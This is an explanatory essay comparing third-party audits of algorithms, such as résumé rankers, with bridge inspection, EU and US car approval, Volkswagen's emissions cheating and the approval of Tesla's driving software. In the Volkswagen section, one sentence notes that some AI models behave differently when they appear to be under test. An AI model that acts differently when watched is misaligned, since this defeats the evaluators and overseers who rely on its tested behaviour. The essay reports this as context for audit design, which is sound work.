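# Independent third-party audits of decision algorithms, compared with bridge inspection and the type certification of cars and aircraft

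## What an independent audit of an algorithm is, and why people compare it with inspecting bridges

In an independent audit of a decision algorithm, someone who did not build the software and does not sell or use it checks it against a written standard and gives a verdict. Employers use such software to rank job applicants, lenders use it to set credit terms, online platforms use it to take down posts, and some cars use it to drive. Proposals for outside inspection of this software go back about a decade, and they tend to argue that since governments do not simply take a builder's word that a bridge will hold or that an airliner will fly, they should not take a software company's word about a system that rejects job applicants.

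The comparison is hard to apply because bridges, cars and aircraft go through quite different kinds of inspection, and the people who call for algorithm audits disagree about what an audit is.

### What the words mean

A decision algorithm is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people or physical actions. It may follow rules that programmers wrote or rules that it derived from past data. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, quoted in Farley and Lansang (2025), defines an automated system more broadly, to include any computation used to "determine outcomes, make or aid decisions". The word "aid" matters because a recruiter who reads only the top thirty of nine hundred ranked résumés still chooses whom to hire, but the software has in effect made most of the rejections.

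A hypothetical vendor sells a résumé-ranking system to 400 employers and sends them an updated version every month. The system scores each résumé for a given vacancy, and recruiters work down the list from the top. Each employer sets its own criteria and cut-off, draws its own applicants, and has its own staff, who may follow the ranking closely or hardly at all. The product therefore has 400 deployments, where a deployment is one system in use by one organisation, with that organisation's settings, data and staff.

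Suppose someone measures how often this invented system places women in the top tenth of its list. Whether that counts as an audit depends on how the term is defined. In *Assessing AI*, Miranda Bogen (2025) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington, found no common usage and observed that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* also finds "no settled understanding" of the term "audit".

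Audits can still be usefully distinguished from other assessments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit may use both, but its purpose is to assure other people that a statement is accurate or that a standard has been met. On this usage, the count of women in the top tenth is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor rules on whether the system meets a written standard for that figure. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who have audited hiring software in New York, requires an audit to end in an outcome, such as pass or fail, on which others can act, whereas an impact assessment typically ends in an open list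 of risks.

This narrow definition excludes the journalists, academics and campaigners who probe systems from outside without formal access. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) credit these people with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, but concede that such outsiders' work does not conventionally count as auditing.

Certification is a further step, a formal statement that the thing examined meets the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, lists testing, inspection and certification as separate activities, and an assessment can have a negative result. An auditor who fails the invented résumé ranker has still completed an audit, but the vendor gets no certificate.

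Checks are classified by who does them. When the vendor's own engineers test the ranker before release, the check is first-party, which is what people usually mean by internal review. When an employer tries the ranker on old applications before signing a contract, the check is second-party, because the employer has an interest as a user. A third-party check comes from someone with neither interest, such as a testing laboratory that has no stake in the vendor and doesn't use the product to hire.

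Sources differ on how to classify a hired consultant. ISO/IEC class a consultant who acts for the maker and under its control as first-party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, classes contractors working for the developer as second-party and only organisations with no contract with the developer as third-party. Raji and colleagues class as third-party the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human-rights effects of the company's entry into Myanmar. Sources also differ on regulators. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, regulators can be second-party, as representatives of consumers, while Raji and colleagues class the US Food and Drug Administration as third-party.

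I don't expect a definition to settle which audits count as independent, and it may not matter much, because readers can learn more from how an audit is arranged than from what it is called. An outside auditor may be, as Raji and colleagues put it, "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor and chooses what the auditor sees, and nobody has to act on the findings.

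### Two ways of inspecting things

Inspectors have to visit each bridge in person and return periodically, because bridges stand on different ground, carry different traffic and decay at different rates. They can infer almost nothing about one bridge from a good report on another, even if the same engineer designed both.

With aircraft, and with cars in Europe, the authority examines a design. The maker submits drawings, test results and sample vehicles, and once the authority approves the type, the maker may produce thousands of copies under that approval. This is called type certification in aviation and type approval in European vehicle law. Since the authority never examines most of the copies closely, it also needs some check that they match the approved design, which is known in the car trade as conformity of production. Approving the design saves much labour, but any mistake in it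 is repeated in every copy.

The second method suits software in one respect, because copies of a program are exact and don't vary through worn tooling or bad welds. But a single examination of the invented ranker may not cover all 400 employers. If one is a hospital hiring nurses and another is a haulage firm hiring drivers, the same code, with different criteria and different applicants, can pass over quite different people. Each deployment is in that respect more like a bridge, and an auditor who has seen only the vendor's copy will not find these differences.

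Neither bridge inspection nor type certification fits an algorithm that is updated monthly very well. A bridge changes slowly between inspections, and an approved aircraft design stays the same until its maker applies to change it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about the most capable general-purpose AI systems can become misleading "within days or weeks".

### Where the proposal came from

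Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made an early case for independent oversight of faulty, biased or malicious algorithms in a November 2016 opinion piece in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). He proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), the slides for a lecture he gave in London the following May, sets out three forms of oversight. Planning oversight happens before a system is switched on. Continuous monitoring happens while the system is in use, and is modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. Retrospective analysis follows a failure, and is modelled on the work of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

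The comparison with structures is clearest in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017). Shneiderman described how a zoning board reviews the plans for a house before construction, and how an inspector later visits the finished building and issues a certificate of occupancy. These checks are meant to ensure that the builder used fire-resistant materials and that the structure can bear the necessary weight. He thought comparable codes for algorithms would take a decade or more to develop, industry by industry.

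The comparison here is with a new house rather than an old bridge, and a building inspector signs off once, at the start. Repeat visits, which are essential to bridge inspection, correspond to continuous monitoring in Shneiderman's scheme, an idea he took from banking. An investigating board would not inspect anything in advance either. Shneiderman reminded a caller that the NTSB is not a regulator and that it investigates failures and makes recommendations. A country could adopt that part of his plan and still have nobody checking a résumé ranker before it went on sale.

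Five years after the PNAS piece, in 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, turned the idea into a scheme. Among the twenty authors were a former chairman of the NTSB, an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re and several roboticists, and the borrowings reflect the company. Their complaint was that ethical principles for AI had multiplied without helping anyone to build or run a system. One survey they cite had collected 84 sets. They offered three principles of their own, meant to be enforceable:

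- **Assessment.** Developers identify the risks before putting a system into use and find acceptable ways to reduce them. The model is partly the building code, a list of minimum specifications, and partly commercial aviation, where makers, operators, staff and regulators look for hazards together.
- **Audit trail.** The system keeps a detailed record of what it did and in what circumstances, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure or a near miss.
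- **Adherence.** The system complies with the rules of the place and the sector in which it operates. An assisted-living robot, for example, might face a city's privacy rules and also the regulations of the health sector.

Falco and colleagues took the auditing itself from accountancy. They recall that the US securities regulator required listed companies to adopt common accounting principles within eighteen months of their introduction in 1973. They want similar rules for AI audits, each with a yes-or-no answer. Since no single authority could police every organisation, they would also enlist insurers, who could refuse cover without an audit, and courts, which could treat an audit as part of the care a company owes to people it might injure.

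The scheme has two limits that matter for hiring software. First, the authors focus on life-critical safety in fields like healthcare, transport and financial trading, and set aside effects on social justice. Their definition of safety includes financial and emotional safety, so it might cover a lost job, but they did not design the scheme to detect discrimination between applicants. Second, as they acknowledge, the "building code" for highly automated systems did not yet exist, so auditors lacked the written rules they need to give yes-or-no answers.

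Others model algorithm audits on financial audits. *Towards algorithm auditing* envisages a new algorithm assurance industry patterned on the auditing of company accounts. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* works out the procedure, using New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 as its test case. That law requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. The framework allows two approaches. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In indirect verification, the company runs the tests and submits the evidence, and the auditor judges whether the work was sound. Indirect verification follows accounting practice and differs from bridge inspection, where the inspector examines the steel in person. In the case of the invented vendor, an auditor using direct assessment would run résumés through the ranker, while one using indirect verification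 would read the vendor's report of having done so. Reading the report costs less, but the paper accepts that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

The standard objection to the accounting model is Enron, the energy company whose auditors let it overstate its profits until it collapsed in 2001. In Communications of the ACM, ForHumanity, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, replies that Enron was an extreme outlier and that the other "99.99%" of audits show what a sound system looks like. I find this weak, because an uneventful audit may have either confirmed accurate accounts or missed false ones, and counting uneventful audits doesn't show which happened.

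Raji and colleagues drew more on failures when they compared US audit programmes in other fields. Their appendix describes thirteen of these programmes, covering areas from company accounts and medical devices to children's toys, organic food and nursing homes. From the comparison they identified five things that a designer has to get right: how to choose targets and set the scope, how to keep auditors independent, what access to give them, what training and standards to require, and what must happen after the audit. They took from drug regulation the idea of a national incident-reporting system, so that complaints could direct auditors to the worst cases, and from finance the idea of a board to oversee the auditors. They also found that every programme gave its auditors some route to confidential information, which outside auditors of AI often lack. They concluded that audits are unlikely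 to make anyone accountable without this institutional work.

The most careful of these comparisons has thirteen entries, but none covers bridge inspection, vehicle type approval or the approval of aircraft designs, which are the examples people give first when they explain algorithm audits. Its one aviation entry is an office that receives reports of safety violations from staff of the Federal Aviation Administration and of the companies the agency certifies.

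Calls for audits have grown louder since. Brundage and colleagues complain that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, and they also mention cars and aeroplanes. But their proposal covers only the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, not companies that merely use them, so it would exclude the 400 invented employers. In September 2026, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* reported a "growing chorus" for independent assessment among policymakers, industry leaders and advocates. It also included a warning that it remains notoriously difficult to build tests that measure what the assessor wants to measure.

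### What an auditor has to settle

Anyone who commissions an audit of the invented résumé ranker has to answer several practical questions in order, because each answer narrows the next. The first is whether the auditor checks the vendor's program or an employer's use of it, and against what written standard. The next are who does the checking, who chooses and pays them, and how much of the system they may examine when the vendor regards its workings as a trade secret. Then come the questions of which tests, with that access, would show that the ranker treats applicants as the standard requires, and how often someone must repeat them, given 400 deployments and a new version every month. The last question is who can make the vendor repair the ranker if it fails, or make an employer stop using it in the meantime.

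## How bridges are inspected, and how inspections fail

On 15 December 1967 the Silver Bridge, a highway bridge over the Ohio River between Ohio and West Virginia, collapsed during the evening rush hour and killed 46 people. One steel link in its suspension chains had cracked. The United States had no nationally coordinated programme of bridge inspection, and Congress ordered one the next year in the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1968. The first National Bridge Inspection Standards appeared in 1971. Congress extended them from federally aided highways to all public roads in 1978, and in 1987 it added special procedures for underwater parts and for steel parts whose failure could bring a bridge down. The latest revision is the Federal Highway Administration's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022).

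### The American regime, step by step

Each state must inspect, or have someone else inspect, the highway bridges within its borders that are more than 20 feet long, except those belonging to federal agencies and tribal governments, which are responsible for their own. The state sends data on every bridge to the National Bridge Inventory, which lists more than 615,000 bridges, according to *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a bridge failure in Pittsburgh.

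A new bridge gets its first inspection within three months of opening. For this and later inspections, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspection procedures* requires a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout. Team leaders qualify through various combinations of education, experience, certification and federal courses. The 2022 rule also requires a registry of certified inspectors, and the inspection report must name the team leader responsible.

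Inspectors work mainly by eye. They give separate ratings to the deck that carries the traffic, the superstructure that holds up the deck, and the substructure that passes the load to the ground. The scale runs from 9 to 0:

| Rating | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 | Excellent, very good | No problems noted |
| 7 | Good | Some minor problems |
| 6 | Satisfactory | Minor deterioration |
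| 5 | Fair | Main structural parts sound, perhaps with minor loss of material |
| 4 | Poor | Advanced loss of material or deterioration |
| 3 | Serious | Main parts seriously affected; local failures possible |
| 2 | Critical | May need closing unless someone monitors it closely |
| 1 | Imminent failure | Closed, though repair may return it to light service |
| 0 | Failed | Out of service and beyond repair |

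The ratings compare a bridge with its condition when new. The lowest rating determines the bridge's overall class, and about 7% of American bridges are classed as poor, meaning that their lowest rating is 4 or below. A poor bridge isn't necessarily unsafe. Engineers judge how much weight it can carry by a separate calculation, the load rating, using the plans and the inspectors' measurements.

Bridges ordinarily get a routine inspection every 24 months. Some steel parts need closer attention because they are in tension and have no backup, so if one breaks, part or all of the bridge will probably fall. Engineers long called these parts fracture-critical, and inspectors must examine them from within arm's reach.

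The 2022 rule ties inspection intervals more closely to risk. Bridges in bad condition need more frequent inspections, although a state may monitor only the part that is in doubt. Bridges that meet specific criteria can go up to 48 months between routine inspections and 72 months between underwater ones. A state that carries out a more rigorous risk assessment can extend some intervals to 72 months. The Federal Highway Administration expects the longer intervals to save between $131 million and $322 million over ten years.

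States must act on certain inspection results. Critical findings include a rating of 2 or below for a main component, a rating of 3 or below for a fracture-critical part, and anything that warrants closure or immediate repair. If a critical finding on the National Highway System involves a closure or a fracture-critical part, the state must notify the federal agency within 24 hours. It must also report monthly on every critical finding until it is resolved. When the load rating shows that a bridge can't safely carry legal traffic, the state must post a weight limit within 30 days, and it must close any bridge that can't carry 3 tons.

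These rules don't give anyone a general power to order repairs. According to the NTSB, Pennsylvania can close a city's bridge or restrict the weight on it but cannot make the city repair it. The federal agency supervises the state and has no direct authority over the city.

Inspectors often work for the bridge's owner or for a contractor. Arkansas has used its own employees to inspect a bridge it partly owns. Pittsburgh could have inspected its bridges itself, but chose engineering firms under contract to the state. By the definitions in the previous section, Arkansas carried out a first-party check, and the Pittsburgh firms count as third parties only on a loose reading. Someone other than the original inspector must review the work, but that person can be a colleague. The federal agency reviews each state's programme every year against 23 measures, partly by sampling bridges. So bridge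 inspection is a weaker precedent for independent audits than its admirers suppose, though it does offer a public standard and a government that checks whether owners follow it.

### How much inspectors disagree

No one comprehensively studied how reliable the inspections were until the standards were thirty years old. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten inspection tasks at seven test bridges. The researchers gave every inspector the same information, instructions and tools, and used questionnaires, interviews and direct measurements to record how the inspectors themselves differed.

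In routine inspections, different inspectors' ratings of a single item spread over as many as five points of the scale. The researchers predicted from the results that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If the average for a superstructure is 4, or poor, about a third of ratings would be at most 2 or at least 6. A rating of 2 or lower would now trigger a critical finding and could lead to an urgent report to Washington. A rating of 6 or higher means minor deterioration, and the superstructure could go another two years without attention.

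These percentages measure agreement among inspectors, who can agree and still be wrong. The results for in-depth inspection are more worrying. The study concluded that in-depth inspection by eye alone was unlikely to detect the specific defects that agencies prescribe it to find. Graybeal, Phares and Rolander (2002) reported from the same experiment, in *Visual Inspection of Highway Bridges*, that inspectors would probably notice widespread deterioration but miss local faults such as cracks.

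The results of routine inspections correlated with the inspector's eyesight and fear of traffic, how rushed the inspector was, and the light. *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability* (2004), another paper from the experiment, found large differences in the number and type of notes and photographs, which make it harder for a reviewer in an office to tell whether a rating was right.

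Newer work at Purdue University tested crack detection rather than condition ratings. Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) believed their *Probability of detection study for visual inspection of steel bridges* to be the first statistically significant study of its kind in the United States. Campbell describes 30 hands-on inspections of full-size specimens with fatigue cracks in known positions. She used the results to fit curves relating crack length to the chance that an inspector finds the crack, and the inspectors' performance varied widely. Campbell, Connor and colleagues (2020) counted false alarms as well as correct detections in *Human factors affecting visual inspection of fatigue cracking in steel bridges*. Both counts are necessary because an inspector who reported a crack everywhere would never miss one. The Purdue work doesn't repeat the 2001 rating exercise, but it gives no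 reason to think that inspectors' results have since become uniform.

### The crack that inspectors missed at Memphis

The Hernando de Soto bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi between Tennessee and Arkansas. Its roadway hangs from steel arches. On each side, a long steel box called a tie girder holds the ends of each arch together, as a string holds a bow. If a tie girder breaks, engineers expect the span to fall. The two states own the bridge jointly, and generally Arkansas inspects it and Tennessee repairs it.

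On 11 May 2021, contractors inspecting the cables of the I-40 bridge saw a gaping fracture in a tie girder. One of them called the emergency number, and the authorities stopped traffic within hours. About 41,000 vehicles a day had been crossing the bridge, according to UALR Public Radio's *How Authorities Missed the Flaw That Nearly Brought Down the I-40 Bridge* (2022). It reopened on 2 August, after repairs that cost about $10 million.

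*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the fracture to two weld repairs that the fabricator made before the bridge opened in about 1973. Hydrogen in the weld metal had produced two large cracks, probably within hours of the repairs. One was 8 inches long and went almost through the plate. An ultrasonic inspection in 1982 found a one-inch flaw in the same weld but missed both large cracks.

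The cracks then stayed as they were for years. The investigators found no sign of fatigue, the gradual crack growth caused by repeated loading. They thought cold weather and heavy traffic had probably combined to start the fracture, which advanced in three sudden steps and stopped after each. The second step made it visible from outside. A kayaker's 2016 photograph appears to show the crack, and drone footage from May 2019 shows it. Inspectors overlooked it for at least three years and possibly more than five, although the state was supposed to examine the girder at arm's length every year.

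Arkansas's transportation department at first blamed one man, announcing that it had dismissed the employee who inspected the bridge in 2019 and 2020 (ARDOT, 2021). ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* reports that he blamed safety concerns about the inspection equipment. But the department later acknowledged that a different inspector had examined the girder in 2018, so replacing one careless person would not have been enough.

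The crack was on film for two years. The drone footage came from a contractor inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, and ARDOT explained that the steel below was outside that job.

Because of the flawed 1982 test, the weld also missed a later check that might have exposed the fault. In 2011 the federal agency warned that the bridge's grade of steel was prone to hydrogen cracking, and recommended ultrasonic testing of tie-girder welds unless the state had already done it. Tennessee had done it in 1982, so nobody repeated the test. Arkansas wrote an inspection protocol for the bridge in 2012 that called for close visual examination of the welds, but the protocol was just 200 words long, according to UALR Public Radio.

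After the closure, a federal review of Arkansas's inspection programme made 18 recommendations but found no compliance issues, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state decided to stop having the same inspector examine a heavy bridge twice in a row and to repeat the ultrasonic tests periodically.

### The decay that inspectors reported in Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow bridge fell about 100 feet into a park on the morning of 28 January 2022, with a bus and four cars on it. A fifth car drove off the edge after the collapse began. Nobody died, but two people were seriously injured.

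The cause was rust. The bridge stood on four sloping legs of weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust if it dries out between wettings. Blocked drains kept sending water down the legs, where it collected with leaves and dirt and kept the protective layer from forming. A plate near the foot of the southwest leg lost most of its thickness and gave way.

Inspectors had been recording the damage for more than sixteen years. In 2005 they noted a 2-by-4-inch hole in that leg. The 2013 report described an 11-by-11-inch hole, which measured 12 by 12 inches by 2021. From 2007 they repeatedly recommended repairs to the legs, with a priority code that allowed the city 24 months, but the city never made the repairs. It did carry out the few recommendations in the two most urgent classes, which concerned weight-limit signs, a corroded light pole and a loose brace. The state's tracking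 system produced reports only on those two classes, and a state engineer told the NTSB that lower priorities "fall off of any type of report".

The NTSB named the city's inaction in its finding of probable cause and listed poor inspections among the contributing causes, although the case has become the standard example of an owner ignoring good inspectors. The inspectors hadn't cleaned off the rust before measuring, so they probably overestimated how much steel remained. They rated the superstructure 4 when their own descriptions supported a 3 or a 2. The plans they used to identify fracture-critical parts omitted the legs because an engineer believed the legs were wholly in compression, but the plate that failed was in tension.

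The load rating was worse. In 2014 engineers calculated that the bridge could carry vehicles of up to 26 tons. They assumed 3 inches of asphalt, but investigators later measured nearly twice that. They calculated the legs' resistance to buckling as if the rusted cross-braces still worked. They also spread the steel loss around the holes over the whole length of the leg, so the calculation treated a dangerous weak spot as a slightly thinner leg. Correcting all three errors would have brought the calculated capacity below 3 tons, and the city would have had to close the bridge.

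The NTSB thought better measurements of the rust were unlikely to have changed the city's response, because the city was already ignoring clear recommendations. Correct labelling probably would have changed it. Holes in a fracture-critical part could have received the top priority code, which requires action within seven days, and the city did act on top-priority items. The inspectors' warnings about the rust were accurate, but they went into a category that the city could neglect without consequence. At Memphis, by contrast, the owners had general federal warnings about bridges of that kind, but no inspector had reported the crack to them.

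### What carries over to algorithms

The bridge inventory is the easiest part of the inspection regime to copy. In 2017 federal officials searched Mississippi's bridge data and found 120 bridges that were still open despite a critical rating. Four of the first six they reviewed needed closure or repair, so they widened the search, which ended with 378 closures. A similar search for the invented résumé ranker would require a list of the 400 employers, showing which version and settings each one uses and what the last audit found. With that list, a regulator that learned of a fault at one employer could look for the same settings at the others.

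Algorithm audits can also use fixed intervals, if the intervals shorten after a bad result. Fixed intervals stop an owner from postponing an audit indefinitely, though the right interval is harder to set for a product updated monthly than for a bridge. The Memphis case also shows that an old test shouldn't excuse a system from a new one unless somebody has checked that the old test covered the right thing.

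A named, qualified leader gives the public someone to question but doesn't guarantee good work, since every team leader at Fern Hollow from 2005 to 2021 met the official requirements. So the most useful thing to borrow may be the blind comparison of inspectors, a research method that isn't part of routine inspection. It would also be easier with software, because every auditor can have an exact copy of a program, whereas bridge researchers have to build steel specimens or bring inspectors to the same few bridges. Researchers could alter a copy of the invented ranker so that it marks down applicants with a career break, then send the altered copy and a clean one to twenty auditors without saying which is which. They would learn how many auditors find the fault and how many report it in the clean copy.

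Auditors can make an averaging error similar to the one at Fern Hollow. An auditor who pools the results of all 400 employers may find that the ranker treats men and women alike, even though it rejects nearly all the women at one employer. Pooling averages that employer's results with those of the other 399, much as the engineers averaged the holes over the length of the leg.

Bridge inspection relies on decay being slow and visible, but decision algorithms can change quickly and in ways that are hard to see. Long intervals between inspections work for rust because the holes at Fern Hollow took years to grow and anyone standing beside the leg could see them. The Memphis fracture advanced in jumps, and inspectors had several chances to catch it only because it happened to stop twice. A software update or an employer's new cut-off can change the ranking of every applicant in a day. A rejected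 applicant usually can't tell whether the ranker treated her worse than others, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions.

The condition scale is also limited because it compares a bridge with its own state when new. If the invented ranker has marked down women since its first release, it hasn't deteriorated, so it would score a 9 on such a scale. Its auditors need a fixed requirement that applies from the first day, so the 3-ton closure limit is a better model for them than the ratings.

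## How cars are approved, and what happened when the car was driven by software

European law sets fixed requirements for new cars, and an official must agree that a design meets them before the maker can sell any. In the United States, the maker declares that its car complies, and the government checks afterwards. Both systems were developed for parts such as brakes, lamps and seat belts, which work in much the same way in a laboratory as on the road. Software can work differently in a laboratory than on the road, as regulators learned from Volkswagen in 2015. In 2026 the Dutch authority approved software that does most of the driving, and other European governments doubted that it was safe enough.

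### Approval before sale in Europe

To have a type of vehicle approved in the European Union, a carmaker first applies to one national authority of its choice, which need not be in the country where it builds the cars. Tesla has a factory near Berlin but sought approval for its driving software from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The application includes drawings and specifications that define what the authority is approving.

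Next, a technical service tests sample vehicles or watches the maker test them. The service is usually a commercial laboratory that the authority has designated as competent. The maker pays it, so it has an obvious reason to keep the maker happy. Some authorities also run tests themselves. Many approvals cover a single part or system, such as a headlamp, which helps explain how RDW can issue about 50,000 a year.

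If the results satisfy the authority, it issues a certificate for the type. The maker then supplies a certificate of conformity with each car it builds, and every other member state must admit the car without testing it again. This rule spares makers 26 further rounds of tests, but it also lets them look for the most lenient authority, and a mistake by one authority affects every member state.

To ensure conformity of production, the authority must verify that the factory can build to the approved design, and it returns periodically to check. This would be the easiest step for the hypothetical résumé ranker, because a short calculation can confirm that two copies of a program are identical.

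National market surveillance authorities test cars already on sale. If a car fails, they can restrict its sale, order a recall or require the maker to correct it.

### Self-certification in the United States

Congress chose a different arrangement in 1966, in which no official approves a car's design in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards, and the maker attaches a label to each car declaring that it meets them. NHTSA buys some cars and has them tested, collects complaints, and investigates suspected defects. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and repair the cars free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses.

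Self-certification is cheaper and gets new designs to buyers sooner. Responsibility stays clearly with the maker, which can't point to a government certificate when something goes wrong. NHTSA can also buy its test cars from dealers, whereas a European maker supplies the samples for approval and can prepare them carefully.

When cars are sold without prior approval, the first people to discover a fault may be those it injures. Tesla could offer its driving software to American drivers without approval because no federal standard required it. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council, reports that NHTSA has since investigated whether the software detects when glare or something else has impaired its cameras, and why cars using it ran red lights. Under type approval, an authority can investigate such questions before approving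 the software.

The choice between the two systems depends a good deal on whether people notice failures and whether a recall can fix them. The American system would suit the invented ranker badly. Drivers know when their brakes fail, but rejected applicants can rarely spot unfair treatment, so a regulator that waited for complaints would receive few. A recall also can't give back a job that went to someone else. But approval in advance would help these applicants only if the test resembled how employers actually use the ranker.

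### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Exhaust emissions are an exception to American self-certification. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a car, and the EPA relies heavily on the maker's own laboratory results. So when Volkswagen cheated, it deceived regulators in both the United States and Europe who had to approve its cars before sale.

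The laboratories measured exhaust while the car stood on rollers and a driver followed a published schedule of speeds, which in Europe lasted about twenty minutes. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised the test and ran the pollution controls fully only while the test lasted. On the road the controls did much less, and the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. More precise laboratory instruments would not have helped, because the cars were clean during the test. Some AI models also behave differently when they appear to be under test, whether or not anyone intended it.

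Outsiders found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected American diesel cars to be cleaner than European ones and commissioned West Virginia University to measure three of them, including two Volkswagens, on the road with portable equipment. Results published in May 2014 showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed tests in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment was not at fault.

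The researchers could show that the cars' emissions were too high but could not explain why. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were responsible, and it recalled cars for a software change that achieved little. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after the EPA and California made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. A university team that found a similar problem in the invented ranker could not force an explanation by withholding approval.

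The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, yet national authorities kept relying on the laboratory test. After the scandal, the EU added a test on public roads, which new types of car have had to pass since September 2017. The EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later tightened the margin. Weather and traffic vary on the road, which makes the results less repeatable but also makes the test harder for software to recognise.

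Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, strengthened the checks on cars after approval. Each country must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per car, and it reviews the work of the national authorities. A country with 400,000 new registrations has to run only ten tests. That may be enough to catch a fault present in every car of a model, as Volkswagen's was, but will probably miss one that appears in a few cars.

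### UN Regulation 185 on automated driving

A self-driving car meets far more situations than a test schedule can cover. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted a regulation for such cars that depends less on fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had said in March that the text relies more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and its reports from the road than on strict pass-or-fail criteria (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

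The safety management system is the maker's set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design until the last car is retired. An auditor checks whether the company has these procedures and follows them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A maker might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at night in a particular city, and support this with simulations, track tests and supervised driving there. The assessor looks for gaps, such as simulations with no pedestrians in dark clothes.

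Makers must also show that their test environments are credible, which for a simulator means that its results match those of real cars. Once the cars are in use, makers must monitor and report how they perform, and each car must carry a recorder for safety data. Overall, the system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

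Neither half of that requirement is numerical, so an assessor has to judge the maker's argument. A maker can tune a car to a published test schedule, as Volkswagen did, but it is harder to tune one to an assessor who may question any step of the argument. However, two competent assessors may disagree about an argument, just as bridge inspectors disagree about a rating. The maker also writes the safety case, so it decides which hazards to discuss first and at what length.

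The assessor's skill therefore matters more than it did with headlamps. In January 2026 the Swiss delegate asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to countries that only accept another country's approval. The British delegate answered that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. So a country that accepts an approval may have nobody able to judge the safety case for cars on its own roads.

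Regulation 185 will probably come into force around January 2027. Under the 1958 agreement that governs it, governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them, so a regulation adopted in June normally takes effect the following January. UN News reported that the rules would take effect in roughly one month, which is probably too early for Regulation 185.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's software

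Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has been the hardest test of European type approval. Regulation 185 doesn't cover it because a human is still supposed to be in charge. FSD steers, brakes, accelerates and overtakes while the driver watches the road, with hands off the wheel but ready to take it. RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, after more than eighteen months of examination, and stressed that a car using it is not self-driving.

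FSD did not fully meet UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Finland's transport agency explained why (Traficom, 2026). The regulation allowed hands-free driving on motorways, but FSD also allows it on other roads. FSD could match its speed to the surrounding traffic when it could not reliably determine the limit. It is also a single learned system that controls the whole drive, while the rules were written for separate functions that an authority could examine one at a time.

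RDW therefore used an exemption for new technology, Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858. The applicant must show that its product is at least as safe as the existing rules require. The approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other countries may recognise it, and all the member states then vote on whether to authorise it throughout the EU.

The approval depends on the driver as much as on the software. Traficom described active monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's primary means of managing risk, but worried about how this would work in practice. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to grasp it before steering, possibly while the software is turning it, and some Teslas have an oddly shaped wheel, which is harder to grip. Tesla warns in its manual of sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. The Finnish officials still thought the system often made safer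 decisions than a human driver, and described their overall view as positive.

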